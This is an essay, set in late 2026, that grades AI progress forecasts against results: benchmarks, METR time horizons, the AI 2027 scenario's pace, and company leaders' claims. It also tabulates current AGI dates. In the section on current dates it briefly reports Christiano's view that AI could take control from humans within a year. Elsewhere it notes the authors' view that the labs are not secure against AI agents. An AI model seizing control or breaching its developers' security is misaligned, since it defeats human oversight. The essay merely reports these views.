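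On these newer questions, the superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than the experts, the reverse of 2022. The superforecasters' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 also rose more over nine months, by 0.39 on a ten-point scale compared with 0.20 for the experts. The scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, puts credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8.

Not every group underestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared volunteers' survey predictions of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 with the actual results. Their median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on simple computer-use tasks, and the result was 73%. Their prediction for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they expected 88%, but the best model reached 81%.

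Forecasters on the website Metaculus have a mixed record too. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, which found that forecasts about AI beat Laplace's rule, but by a smaller margin than forecasts on other subjects. An older Open Philanthropy study of a Metaculus prize tournament found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. The site's dates for general AI also swung widely. One began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years for little apparent reason, and fell again in April 2022, when Google published a larger language model that mostly confirmed an existing trend.

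### A forecast overtaken in a month

On January 14, 2026, Cotra recorded a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record at the time was about five hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

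Cotra's first forecast now looks better than she expected. In November, METR's tests put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, the top of her original range and less than half of her revised guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then, and a better model could still appear before the end of December. But an event given a one-in-five chance is only a mild surprise, and she may have corrected too far after a single noisy measurement.

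She had also given a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of 2026, with no humans needed. Some other forecasters told her this seemed high. If it doesn't happen, she will get a Brier score of 0.01, while someone who said 1% will get 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, and we can't tell from one question which of them understood AI research better.

### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

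*AI 2027* grades its scenario by pace instead of by probabilities, comparing how long something took in reality with how long it took in the scenario. The scenario, published in April 2025, had the leading AI company worth $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October. The scenario allowed about two months and OpenAI took about six, which is one-third of the scenario's pace.

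In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. The average depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging over categories gave 58–66%, while averaging over single predictions gave 75% and the middle one was at 84%. Some of the individual results were:

- **Software bugs.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
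- **Revenue.** OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- **Time horizons.** AI kept pace with the model's central path, at 1.04 times the predicted speed, but reached only 0.66 times the speed of the curve on the chart the authors had actually published, which contained an error.
- **Uplift.** The authors now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had believed, so their estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for the start.

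By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's. Some of the increase came from new data, but they had also dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two figures are based on different sets of predictions. Todd adds that the scenario predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact earning about $65 billion.

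The scenario has been less accurate about politics and public opinion. Its chapter on mid-2026 has China's government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing computing power. The authors see no sign of this. They had expected the leading company to be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, but they think neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is secure against today's AI agents. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would become as a public issue. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no change, though they suspect it was the wrong one. They did better on the gap between American and Chinese models. They had put it at six months, and it was about four by one index of AI ability.

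A forecaster can turn the pace into a date by dividing the scenario's time to each milestone by it. In the scenario, AI takes over coding about 21 months after publication, around the start of 2027, and reaches superintelligence after about 33 months, by the end of that year.

| Pace | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
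| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | Late 2029 |

The authors give mid-2027 for the Automated Coder (AC) at a pace of 75% and early 2028 at 60%. The superintelligence column is less reliable because it applies the same slowdown to a feedback loop that nobody has yet observed as to benchmark scores and company revenue. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period from AC to superintelligence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

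The measures can also give very different results. In a critique of the February grades, the newsletter Second Thoughts noted that uplift was only 17% of its predicted level. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI's speedup of research had reached the level the scenario predicted for five months after that. This is a pace of about 126% (24 months of the scenario in 19). At that pace AC would have arrived around August 2026, but in November the group still described AI as only close to AC. Either coding and research are not advancing together as the scenario assumed, or at least one of the uplift estimates is far off.

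### What company leaders predicted

The people who run AI companies have often given the earliest dates. They see models before anyone else does, but they also gain customers and investors if people believe that great progress is near. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven well-known predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked only one as correct. All three of the settled predictions by company leaders had missed:

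- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Todd judged the same people much less harshly, finding them only a little too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

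Much of this disagreement comes from how the predictions are graded. Todd treats a prediction that comes true a year late as a modest error, while the ledger records it as a miss. Amodei's prediction also doesn't specify whose code counts, and an AI company could reach 90% long before an average employer does. Musk's prediction is harder to excuse as merely late, because METR found at Anthropic that, ten months after the deadline, the best human researchers could still do things AI could not.

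Whether Altman's prediction passes depends on the grader, because he set no threshold for agents joining the workforce. A grader can pass him on the growing use of agents, but has to fail him if agents must hold whole jobs. *AI 2027* had made a similar prediction, that AIs in 2025 would work more like employees than assistants. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked it "fairly accurate", citing Anthropic's coding agent, which was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025.

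Some of the boldest predictions came true. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, forecast the coming progress in mathematics, and Todd names him as one of the few who did. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and announced that month that it had succeeded, though this was its own assessment.

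The ledger overstates its single success by crediting Yudkowsky with predicting the Olympiad gold medal because he took that side of the bet with Christiano. He had only said that the chance was at least 16%, twice Christiano's figure. He deserves a better score than Christiano, as the log and Brier scores show, but giving an event a 16% chance is not predicting that it will happen. The ledger also favors the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than what company leaders usually say.

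### Where the main dates stand in December 2026

Few current forecasts give a date for superintelligence itself. Most date an earlier milestone, and some of the forecasts are much older than others.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team working without AI | Probably 2027 | November 2026 |
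| The same | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | A little under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, interviewer | Superintelligence | By 2030 | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI": as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields | By early 2027 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | October 2025 |
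| LEAP's experts | AGI: beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, 25% by 2039 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP's superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts' survey of researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 | October 2023 |
| The same | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | Median 2116 | October 2023 |
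| Metaculus | General AI: passes a Turing test, answers expert questions, passes programming interviews, assembles a Lego set | Late 2020s or early 2030s | 2022 |

The Metaculus entry is the oldest, and its question is among the easiest to satisfy, apart from the Lego task, which requires a robot. In April 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* put the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s. The Metaculus entry, these estimates, LEAP's figures and the researchers' 2023 answers all predate METR's report on Anthropic.

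Anthropic's date, for AI that matches a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, is the closest. Redwood Research credits the company for making a prediction, but wishes it were more precise and included predictions for the years before then. AI already meets the description in mathematics, where it has solved problems that the best mathematicians could not. The rest of the description is further off. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which is AI doubling the speed of progress. That could happen well before AI matches a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

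OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target, like Yudkowsky's 2010. The company hopes to meet it but hasn't said how likely that is. Other companies' dates are less precise. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by 2030.

The forecasters who gave new dates in November changed them substantially. Christiano, who had thought the Olympiad medal unlikely, now says that AI could take control from humans within six to twelve months if companies do not pause. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility. If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028.

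### Does accuracy on benchmarks carry over to superintelligence?

Nobody can yet score these forecasters on superintelligence itself. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, someone who gave it a 10% chance of arriving by then will get a Brier score of 0.01 and someone who gave it 1% will get 0.0001, so both will look good. It is unclear whether their scores on benchmarks and revenue show whom to believe about superintelligence.

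The errors in these forecasts may carry over to AGI dates, because most were in the same direction. LEAP's members and the 2022 survey's respondents mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. People who assume that progress will slow down on a mathematics test are probably making the same assumption when they put AGI in 2050. If so, their AGI dates are too late for the same reason. LEAP's experts have been surprised repeatedly, yet most have barely changed their view of AI's impact by 2040. Among the panel members who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier rating.

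Second Thoughts objected that the 65% pace figure for *AI 2027* mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are only loosely related to real-world ability. A co-author of the scenario replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken its prediction. Revenue is a fair answer to the complaint about benchmarks, because customers pay for work that AI does for them and not for test scores. But it can grow a great deal while AI does only the kinds of work it already does well.

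Benchmark scores are evidence for one view of superintelligence over another only if the two views predicted different scores. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance to the view that superintelligence is near. If that view made this year's results 60% likely and the rival view made them 20% likely, the reader should raise the 30% to 56%. If both views made the results equally likely, it should stay at 30%. The 2025 results were closer to the second case. Epoch AI found that people who expected AGI soon and people who expected it much later had predicted the benchmarks about equally well, because their disagreement was about what would happen after that year. One year and a few benchmarks are not much evidence, and nobody has yet compared how much the 2026 results in mathematics surprised each group.

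AI's abilities are also uneven, so a correct forecast of one may be little evidence about another. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt expected AI's time horizon on large programming tasks with easily checked results to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be about twenty times as long, and he thinks more than a hundred times is plausible. He forecast a general trend much better than the difference between two kinds of programming, and the difference between programming and running a hospital is surely larger.

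Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Sceptics predicted this, but so did almost everyone who expects superintelligence soon. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists shows the risk of inferring AI's effect on jobs from its abilities. He thought AI would do better than radiologists within five years. His forecast is listed as wrong in the ledger because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, but that growth could have happened even if he had been right about the software.

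A forecaster who accepts the data bottleneck that Tadepalli describes between SAR and superintelligence could have predicted every benchmark result correctly and still give a late date. Nearly all the benchmark questions on which forecasters have a track record have answers that a computer can check. Those who expect superintelligence soon and those who expect it late disagree mostly about work whose results take years to judge, and neither group has a track record of forecasting such work.
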